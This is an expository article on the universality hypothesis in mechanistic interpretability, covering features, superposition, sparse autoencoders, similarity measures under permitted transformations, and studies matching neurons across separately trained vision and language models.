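# Levels at which neural networks can share features, from identical neurons to analogous algorithms

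## Background: neurons, features and the claim that networks share them

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn to represent the same properties of their inputs and to compute with them in the same ways. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure it carries out. Later researchers have mostly used the version of the hypothesis that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out in *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal Distill. If the hypothesis is true, researchers may be able to reuse a detector, label or explanation from one model on the next; otherwise, they have to interpret every new model from scratch.

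Calling two networks "the same" can mean that their neurons match one for one, or only that they share a general way of solving a problem. People have used "universality" for both.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, such as an image or a token of text (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of $n$ activations is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ in an $n$-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of that vector. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues analyzed, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

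The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. Some activation spaces have no privileged basis. One is the residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Another is the space of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a model. In the paper's thought experiment, multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$ changes the coordinates completely but leaves the outputs unchanged. So two networks can compute the same function and still differ in every coordinate of a layer.

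A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a text being in Korean. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. If features $1, 2, \dots$ have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2 + \dots$. A neuron that detects only one feature is the special case in which the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis. The best-known evidence for this model comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

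Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, since cat-plus-car would count as a feature. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that networks have discovered and people have not. They settle loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. This definition is also a problem for studying universality, because the word "reliably" presupposes that large networks converge on the same properties, which is part of what the hypothesis claims.

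The direction model has exceptions too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, cites work in which language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, which they use for calendar arithmetic. The review also describes an apparent exception in a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) could not recover which squares held black pieces and which held white, but it succeeded when researchers looked for the player's "own" and "opponent's" pieces instead. Whether researchers find that a feature is a direction therefore depends partly on which features they look for.

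### Superposition

Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it as strongly as possible and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it isn't responding to some subtle property that all three share. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

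The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more features by giving each one such a direction. This causes interference, because an active feature also looks like slight activity in others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together and interference is low. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

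Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that compresses five features into two numbers, $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the features' values and the columns of $W$ are their directions. When the features are always present, the trained network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so if they have length one, a feature that is fully on also produces a value of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along each neighbour's direction. This interference adds error to the output unless the network filters it out.

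Five directions cannot line up with two axes, so superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also draws. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Only one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model's average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

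Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can miss a feature that both of them have. In InceptionV1, for example, a middle layer contains a neuron that detects cars. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. If these layers belonged to two different networks, a search for a match to the car neuron would find either nothing or a dog detector.

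### Sparse autoencoders

To get at features that lie across neurons, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The technique is a form of dictionary learning, which rebuilds each data point from a few entries of a large learned "dictionary" of directions. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

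$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}).$$

The encoder, on the right, turns the $n$ activations into a code $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with many more than $n$ entries, and the function $\sigma$ (a ReLU or something similar) sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the left, multiplies each nonzero entry by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards the original $\mathbf{x}$ and penalises the code for having many nonzero entries. A latent is one entry of the code together with its column.

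The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. Their largest had 131,072 latents, and the one they examined most closely had 4,096. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the training objective rewards good reconstruction from few latents and doesn't measure how the model later uses the activations. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They lean towards the first view because they found similar features in different models, which suggests to them that features exist beyond the individual model. This gives people a reason to want the universality hypothesis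 to be true besides the labour it would save.

SAEs alone do not settle the matter, because each is fitted to one model's activations. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, points out that two models' dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, so latent 1,204 in one need not match latent 1,204 in the other. In practice, researchers train a new set of SAEs for each family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a suite of interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the previous suite for Gemma 2. He et al., who call this kind of training "still highly resource-intensive", take the success of SAEs on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as a sign that they reflect how language models organise information in general. That seems too quick, because the same method could succeed on each family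 and still produce different latents.

### Circuits and algorithms

Weights connect features in one layer to features in the next. A circuit is a subgraph of the network made of such features and connections, which together carry out some task. In a simple example from InceptionV1, the incoming weights of a car neuron make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Curve detectors build on smaller curve detectors in an earlier layer, through positive weights laid out along the curve each one detects. Small detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit them. Olah and colleagues understood this circuit well enough to set all the weights by hand and get units that behaved much like the originals.

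The algorithm is the procedure a circuit carries out, described without mentioning particular neurons or weights. In this case it is "at every point along the curve, check for a short curve running the same way". A second network could carry out the same algorithm with other neurons, other weights, or a different number of layers.

### The claim of 2020

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which its authors call deliberately speculative. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. The third claim in *Zoom In* is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

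Olah and colleagues supported the claim with two features, a curve detector and a detector of places where fine detail meets coarse, which helps to find the edges of objects. Both appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which are image classifiers with quite different designs. A couple of low-level features also appeared in models trained on a dataset of places rather than the usual ImageNet pictures. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features are the rule or the exception. They knew of earlier studies that had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but did not think correlation was enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same images and still be different features. They wanted a careful characterisation of several features, proof that those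 same features recur in many models, and then proof that the same pattern of weights connects them.

The essay never defines "analogous". Its glossary has entries for "circuit", "direction", "feature" and "universal feature" (one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks"), but none gives a test for when features in two models are counterparts. The discussion of universality uses "analogous" and "same" almost interchangeably, but an earlier passage also applies "analogous" to units that detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which are different features with mirrored roles in a single network. Four years later, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) still reported that analogous features have "no standardized definitions".

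In *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of small networks trained on algebra problems, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split the hypothesis in two. The strong version holds that "the same features and circuits arise in all models" trained in similar ways. The weak version holds only that models share general principles, which researchers can hope to understand, and that each model implements them "in features and circuits in a somewhat arbitrary way". Bereska and Gavves later reworded both versions and used "analogous" for the weak one: models converge on analogous solutions, but the particular features and circuits vary with the seed, architecture and training settings. By that wording, the 2020 claim is a weak one. Yet the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues associate with universality "in the strongest sense", to be catalogued across models, depends on the strong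 version. The original claim is also broader in scope, since it covers different tasks, while Chughtai and colleagues refer only to similar training.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls efforts to understand large language models "practically doomed" if universality is false. Olah and colleagues were less pessimistic. They thought researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues would instead put the effort into automated techniques that work directly on the models people care about. The less pessimistic view looks right, because SAE training already goes some way towards such automation and doesn't need any two models to share a latent, although it has to be paid for again with each model.

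### Which models researchers compare

Evidence for universality also depends on how different the two models were to begin with. Four kinds of pair are common:

- **Two seeds.** The architecture and the training data are the same and only the random starting state differs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models of this kind, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed another five through training. Agreement here says that the outcome does not hinge on chance. It does not say whether a different design would have led to the same place.
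- **Two sizes.** Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m, with 6 layers of 512 dimensions, to Pythia-160m, with 12 layers of 768. A complete one-to-one pairing of neurons is impossible from the start.
- **Two architectures.** AlexNet against a residual network is an example. For language models there is an extra obstacle, because models may cut text into different tokens. Lan and colleagues paired latents by how they fire on the same tokens, so they kept to models that share a tokenizer, such as Gemma-1-2B and its successor Gemma-2-2B.
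- **A base model and its fine-tune**, for example Gemma-2-9B and the version trained further to follow instructions. The second model starts from the weights of the first, so whatever they share may simply be inherited. As evidence of convergence that counts for little, but anyone who wants to reuse a probe after an update has exactly this pair.

As a check, Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia-70m. Their latents matched only in part, so a mismatch between the latents of two models may come from the SAEs.

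## How the permitted transformations define a level of sameness

A claim that two networks match needs to specify the objects compared, the transformations applied first, and how close the result had to be. According to the blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, most disputes over whether networks converge come from different choices on these points, not from conflicting data.

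The choices are easiest to write down for activations. Run $N$ inputs through both networks and record one layer of each as matrices $R$ and $R'$, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the two equivalent with respect to a group of transformations $\mathcal{T}$ if some $\varphi$ in $\mathcal{T}$ gives $\varphi(R) = R'$. Separately trained networks almost never match exactly, so in practice the condition needs a tolerance:

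$$\min_{\varphi \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert \varphi(R) - R' \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

If A is exactly equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is exactly equivalent to C. If equivalence only has to hold within a tolerance, A and C may differ by more than that tolerance, because the errors can add up.

The same choices define the other levels, although there the objects are no longer lists of activations.

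| Level | Objects | Permitted differences | Evidence of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Activations of single neurons | Order and positive scale | Correlation between paired neurons |
| Geometry | Activation vectors of a layer | Rotation and reflection | Distance left after the best rotation |
| Linear content | Activation vectors of a layer | Any invertible linear map | Error of the best linear prediction |
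| Latents | Two SAE dictionaries | Order, sign and scale | Correlation between paired latents |
| Circuits | Graphs of components and connections | Names and positions of the components | Effects of altering corresponding parts |
| Algorithms | Steps and intermediate results | Whatever features and components carry out each step | Whether alterations have the effects the procedure predicts |

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines the "latents" row exactly for two SAEs trained on the same activations. Some reordering of the second SAE's latents, with sign flips, must bring its dictionary within $\varepsilon_D$ of the first's and its codes within $\varepsilon_z$ of the first's on almost every input. Lan and colleagues combine two rows for their "analogous features". They pair the latents of two models, then test whether the paired decoder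 directions have the same arrangement up to rotation.

Measured similarity also depends on how neurons are paired. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, construct two networks of three neurons each, with no neurons in common, and a third network containing all six. If each neuron is paired with its best match, both small networks match the large one perfectly, although they score zero against each other. Under this rule, a wide network or a large dictionary will look similar to almost everything. Lan and colleagues pair latents this way but then discard cases where several latents are paired with the same partner.

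### Which transformations to permit

The safest transformations to permit are those that don't change what the network computes. In a ReLU layer, reordering the neurons along with their outgoing weights leaves the output the same. So does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that combinations of reordering and positive rescaling are the only invertible linear maps that can be applied before a ReLU and undone by another linear map after it. For a sigmoid, another common activation function, only reorderings have this property.

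A rotation applied before a network's activation function generally can't be undone after it. Godfrey and colleagues took a trained image classifier, transformed the output of one layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis, so rotating it leaves the model's output unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes to match. According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization, this holds exactly for models that use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size. LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026)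 describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in the RMSNorm form. So a comparison of residual streams should permit at least rotation. In practice, though, some axes become special. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites work that attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

Allowing any invertible linear map is more permissive still. It can be justified on the grounds that the next layer starts with a linear step, which could undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, preferred to stop at rotations, which preserve distances and angles between activation vectors. They pointed out that gradient descent does not treat all linear maps alike. They also had a more practical objection. If a researcher tests 512-neuron layers on 500 inputs, and the activation vectors in each network are linearly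 independent, an exact linear map between the two always exists, even if one "network" produces random noise.

### Invariance

A similarity measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either network's representation leaves the score unchanged. The measure cannot distinguish representations that differ only by that transformation. Two networks can therefore get a perfect score on a rotation-invariant measure without having any neuron in common. Rotation invariance is sometimes unsuitable. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". A rotation would destroy these meanings.

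A looser class of transformations makes agreement easier to find, partly because it contains the stricter class, so every match under the stricter class also counts under the looser one. It also has more adjustable parameters, which make it easier to fit unrelated networks. For a layer of 512 neurons, reordering and rescaling offers 512 scales and a choice of order, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters, and a linear map has 262,144. Fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others removes much of the advantage from extra parameters, but not the advantage from containing the stricter class. If any one-to-one function is allowed, all networks that give different inputs different activations count as "the same", so the claim has no content.

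### Two features in two models

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent features with mean zero and variance one. Model A has a neuron for each, so its activations are $(f_1, f_2)$. Model B's two neurons are

$$b_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The correlation between $f_1$ and $b_1$ is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The other three cross-model correlations have the same size, and one of them is negative. No reordering helps, because each neuron in B shares exactly half its variance with each neuron in A. Yet the matrix

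$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

carries A's activations into B's without error. (Strictly, $Q$ is a rotation combined with a reflection. The literature usually calls both "rotation".) So the two models differ as neurons and are identical as spaces.

The difference matters when someone moves a tool between A and B. In A, the steering vector $(1, 0)$ raises $f_1$ by one and leaves $f_2$ unchanged. Copied into B, it raises $b_1$ by one. Since $f_1 = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt2$, this raises both features by 0.71, so $f_1$ rises less than intended and $f_2$ rises when it should not change. Multiplying the vector by $Q$ first gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which raises $f_1$ by one in B and leaves $f_2$ unchanged.

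Something similar seems to happen in language models. The preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. Three steering vectors copied unchanged from one model disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original's. An SAE from the first model also failed on the others, and from the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

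### What singles out a direction

Whether someone who saw only model B's activations could discover that the features are $f_1$ and $f_2$, and not $b_1$ and $b_2$, depends on how the features are distributed. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped), $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also independent Gaussians with variance one. The cloud of activation vectors is then round, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* gives the general proof. An algorithm that has to return directions will still return some, but *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that random fluctuations in the sample will determine which ones.

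Now suppose each feature is zero on 99% of inputs and is 10 or −10, equally often, on the rest. Its variance is still one, but almost all the activation vectors lie on a cross, whose arms run along the neuron axes in A and at 45° to them in B. Each of B's neurons is active on about 2% of inputs, while the directions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are active on 1%, so a search for the sparsest description returns $f_1$ and $f_2$ in both models. Independent component analysis is a set of techniques for unmixing signals. The review *Independent component analysis* explains that these techniques can recover the sources, up to order, sign and scale, if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and there are as many measurements as sources.

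Superposition violates the last condition because there are more features than neurons. Dictionary learning has another guarantee. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states it in terms of the "spark" of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most $m$ features are active at a time and the spark exceeds $2m$, each activation vector has only one such decomposition. Elhage and colleagues' small network, for example, learned a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Any two of its directions are linearly independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee holds only for $m = 1$. When two features are active together, other pairs can produce the same vector.

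This guarantee assumes a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that learning the right dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs. Their conditions for near-uniqueness include the requirement that no two latents always occur together, since no data could separate two latents that did.

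The network's own computation can also single out directions. When both toy models pass through a ReLU, A's outputs bend where $f_1 = 0$ and where $f_2 = 0$, while B's bend along the two diagonals. No linear map turns one set of bends into the other, so the perfect match before the ReLU is lost after it. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) considers networks that match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) in two adjacent layers. It shows that every "used" neuron must then match a neuron in the other network up to scale. A neuron is used if the inputs to its ReLU fall on both sides of zero and the next layer reads the result. The guarantee weakens when a layer has spare capacity. If a task requires 100 used neurons and the layer has 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for only a tenth of the layer.

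So the directions are arbitrary only if neither source fixes them, as with Gaussian features in a residual stream.

### Why the levels do not form a ladder

The first three levels in the table go from strictest to loosest, provided every neuron is first scaled to unit variance. Every reordering of neurons is a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. Rescaling individual neurons isn't a rotation, though, so without the scaling to unit variance, two networks whose neurons differ only in scale pass the first test and can fail the second.

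The order stops there because the remaining levels compare different things. Suppose two language models both have features for "French", "formal" and "formal French". The first computes the third feature by combining the other two, while the second has learned a list of polite French phrases. Comparing their features would show a complete match, but their circuits differ, so the models will make different mistakes on a formal French text that contains none of those phrases.

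Two networks could run the same algorithm on features that do not pair up one to one. For example, a network can track nested brackets by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. One network might store the running depth as a position along a single direction, while another gives each depth its own feature. McCann found both formats in successive stages of one small network.

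Matching outputs are even weaker evidence of sameness. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can behave alike even when their representations differ, but if the models behave differently, their representations must differ too, by the final layer at the latest.

### Inherited and converged sameness

Biologists distinguish two reasons why species resemble each other. A bat's wing and a human hand contain corresponding bones because both species inherited them from a common ancestor, which is homology. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing do the same job but evolved separately, which is analogy. Networks have both kinds of resemblance. Two fine-tunes of one base model share an ancestor, as do two networks with the same initial weights or a shared frozen layer. Networks trained independently from different seeds have no common ancestor, so whatever they share must come from the data, the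 task, the architecture or the training method. (The term "analogous features" is unrelated to this distinction. It concerns how features are arranged, wherever they came from.)

When networks share features because they were given the same weights, the match is weak evidence for universality, but it can let a tool built for one network work in another. McCann trained five copies of the bracket network, giving four of them the first one's input and output weights and keeping those weights frozen. One steering vector, which shifted the predicted depth, worked almost equally well in all the copies because the shared output weights fixed its direction. Another, which acted on a direction inside the network, lowered the copies' accuracy at a strength that had no effect on the original. In the Pythia models, which shared no weights, all three vectors failed. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases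 in Neural Network Representations* (2023), freezing shared early layers likewise gave separately trained networks a consistent set of axes.

Networks that start from the same weights can end up using different coordinates after further training. When McCann applied an SAE from an early checkpoint of one Pythia model (step 3,000) to the final checkpoint (step 143,000), it did worse than predicting the average activation. After a rotation, it explained 73% of the variance.

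The SAEs used to compare networks can also share a random initialization. McCann also found that SAEs from different Pythia seeds had closely matching decoder directions before any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same spaces differ by a random rotation, because the best match among several thousand random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, which would produce such a high average. This is a guess, but anyone who compares dictionaries should rule it out by giving each SAE its own seed.

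### Correlational and causal tests

Most of the tests so far are correlational. They compare the two networks' activations on the same inputs, which doesn't show whether either network uses what it represents. In the bracket network, removing two attention heads barely changed the loss, even though their weights were as large as those of important heads.

A causal test changes something and compares the consequences. In one such test, called stitching, a researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small connecting layer. Godfrey and colleagues stitched image classifiers that were about 91% accurate. A connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons reduced accuracy by less than about 10% at most layers, and an unrestricted linear layer reduced it even less. Because they fitted the connecting layer to keep accuracy high, the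 result shows that the second network can use the first one's information after conversion, but not that the two process it in the same way.

Another version removes corresponding parts and compares the damage. McCann aligned the copies of the bracket network with the original as closely as the symmetries allowed, then removed ten components one at a time. The damage in the original correlated with the damage in the copies at only 0.52 to 0.69, although three of the four copies met a strict standard for matching outputs. Anyone who wants to reuse an explanation of how a model works, rather than a description of what it represents, needs this kind of test.

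### Baselines

A similarity score means little without a score for networks or pairings that should not match. Which comparison is needed depends on the claim.

The baseline for a claim that particular features correspond is random pairing. Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times, compute the score each time and count how often a random pairing scores at least as high as the real one. For groups of latents about one subject, such as emotions, they also draw random groups of the same size, because any two groups might look somewhat alike. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but even a small resemblance can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap between the real and random scores also matters.

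If the claim is that training produced the similarity, the baseline is a pair of untrained networks. Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, whatever its weights. Yamins and Nayebi point out that untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Random pairing doesn't rule out similarity that exists without training, since an untrained network also responds to each photograph in its own consistent way. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a partial alternative, which is to subtract an estimate of a confounding similarity from each network before comparing them.

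The baseline also has to use the same number of inputs as the measurement. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes a test of how often a vision model and a language model agree on which item in a collection is nearest to a given one. Agreement fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 items to about 0.001 with 15 million, which the essay treats as a collapse. But chance agreement fell even more, from one in 1,024 to one in 15 million, so agreement relative to chance rose roughly a hundredfold.

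## Matching individual neurons

At the strictest level, two networks are the same if their neurons can be paired one to one so that the two neurons in each pair respond alike. This usually means that their activations are highly correlated over a large set of inputs. Neurons that differ only in scale should still match at this level, and correlation ignores scale. Researchers rarely expect every neuron to have a match, so they report how many do.

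### How researchers find matches

They run the same inputs through both networks and record each neuron's activation at every token or, in an image network, at every position in every image. Then they correlate every neuron in the first network with every neuron in the second. For two networks with two neurons each, the result might be:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 |

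The number of matches depends on how researchers choose pairs from this matrix. Greedy assignment, or semi-matching, gives each neuron in A its best partner in B, so A1 and A2 both get B1. Optimal one-to-one matching maximises the total correlation without using any neuron twice. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.20 for the other one-to-one pairing. Some researchers keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best partner. This method matches A1 with B1 and drops A2 and B2.

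Strict one-to-one matching cannot pair every neuron when the networks differ in size. Khosla and Williams solve this with soft matching, which can split a neuron's weight among several partners. Each neuron in a network of $N_x$ neurons distributes a total weight of $1/N_x$, and each neuron in the other network receives a total of $1/N_y$. The score is the highest weighted average correlation that any such split achieves. In their six-neuron example, greedy assignment gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, but soft matching gives 0.5 because half the weight has to go to neurons without a counterpart.

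Most studies then set an arbitrary minimum correlation. They also need a baseline, because the best of 100,000 candidates will correlate to some extent with almost any neuron. One baseline shuffles the inputs to one network, so that the two networks no longer respond to the same input at the same time. Another replaces one network's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, which tests whether neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same space.

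### Four copies of an image classifier

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, described their study as a first attempt to find out whether different networks learn the same features. They trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet from different random seeds. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. For most neurons, greedy and one-to-one matching gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

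Matches became scarcer in deeper layers:

| Layer | Neurons (channels) | No match above 0.5 | Error of an unrestricted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so the matching was repeated with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

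The last column comes from a test of whether unmatched neurons correspond to several neurons together. Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict each neuron, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did almost as well as the full map, with an error of 0.392 instead of 0.372. Many neurons without a single counterpart therefore correspond to a small group of neurons.

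The maps for the three deeper layers performed badly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why. Poor fitting may be part of the reason. A penalty only restricts the map, yet a mild one lowered the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, so the map fitted without a penalty was evidently far from the best one available. Its high error is therefore poor evidence that the deeper layers of different networks have little in common.

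Spectral clustering matches groups of neurons instead of starting from a target neuron. Li and colleagues put the neurons of both networks into one graph, linked them by their correlations, and divided the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. One group contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. They concluded that some features appear reliably in every network while others do not, and that networks share small subspaces but span them with different basis vectors (different individual neurons). The evidence for shared subspaces is strongest in the first two layers, where the sparse maps worked.

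Neurons that match well across networks can still differ in the scale of their activations. In the second layer, a neuron that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27. An activation threshold chosen for the first neuron would be far too high for the other two.

### Rosetta neurons in vision models

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matches between networks that differ in much more than their seed. Their eight vision models included classifiers, models trained without labels, and generators that produce images from random noise. A generator can't take a photograph as input, so they had it produce 1,600 images, ran the other models on them, and compared where in each image the neurons were active. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was among the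 other's five nearest neighbours, and then merged near-duplicates.

Typically about 50 shared concepts remained, including heads, hands, contours and the colour red. By changing the matched neurons' target activations and searching for an input that produced them, the researchers could empty a glass of beer in a generated picture. This suggests that the matched neurons are useful for controlling the image, although the search changed the generator's input rather than the neurons directly. Some matches may reflect only correlated surroundings. For example, in a picture with no tongue visible, a "tongue" neuron in each of two models was active where a dog's tongue would normally be. The matches show that some neurons recur across very different designs, but a count of shared concepts doesn't show how typical those neurons are.

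### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues measured the share in language models. They took the neurons from the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that apply an activation function to each coordinate separately. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other seeds, over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons and averaged the difference over the four models:

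$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. They called a neuron universal if this "excess correlation" exceeded 0.5. This threshold is demanding, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.85 fails if some random mixture reaches 0.40. But the greedy assignment is lenient, because it lets several neurons count as universal by matching the same partner.

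Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. A neuron that matched well in one seed usually matched well in the others, and the best matches tended to lie at similar depths.

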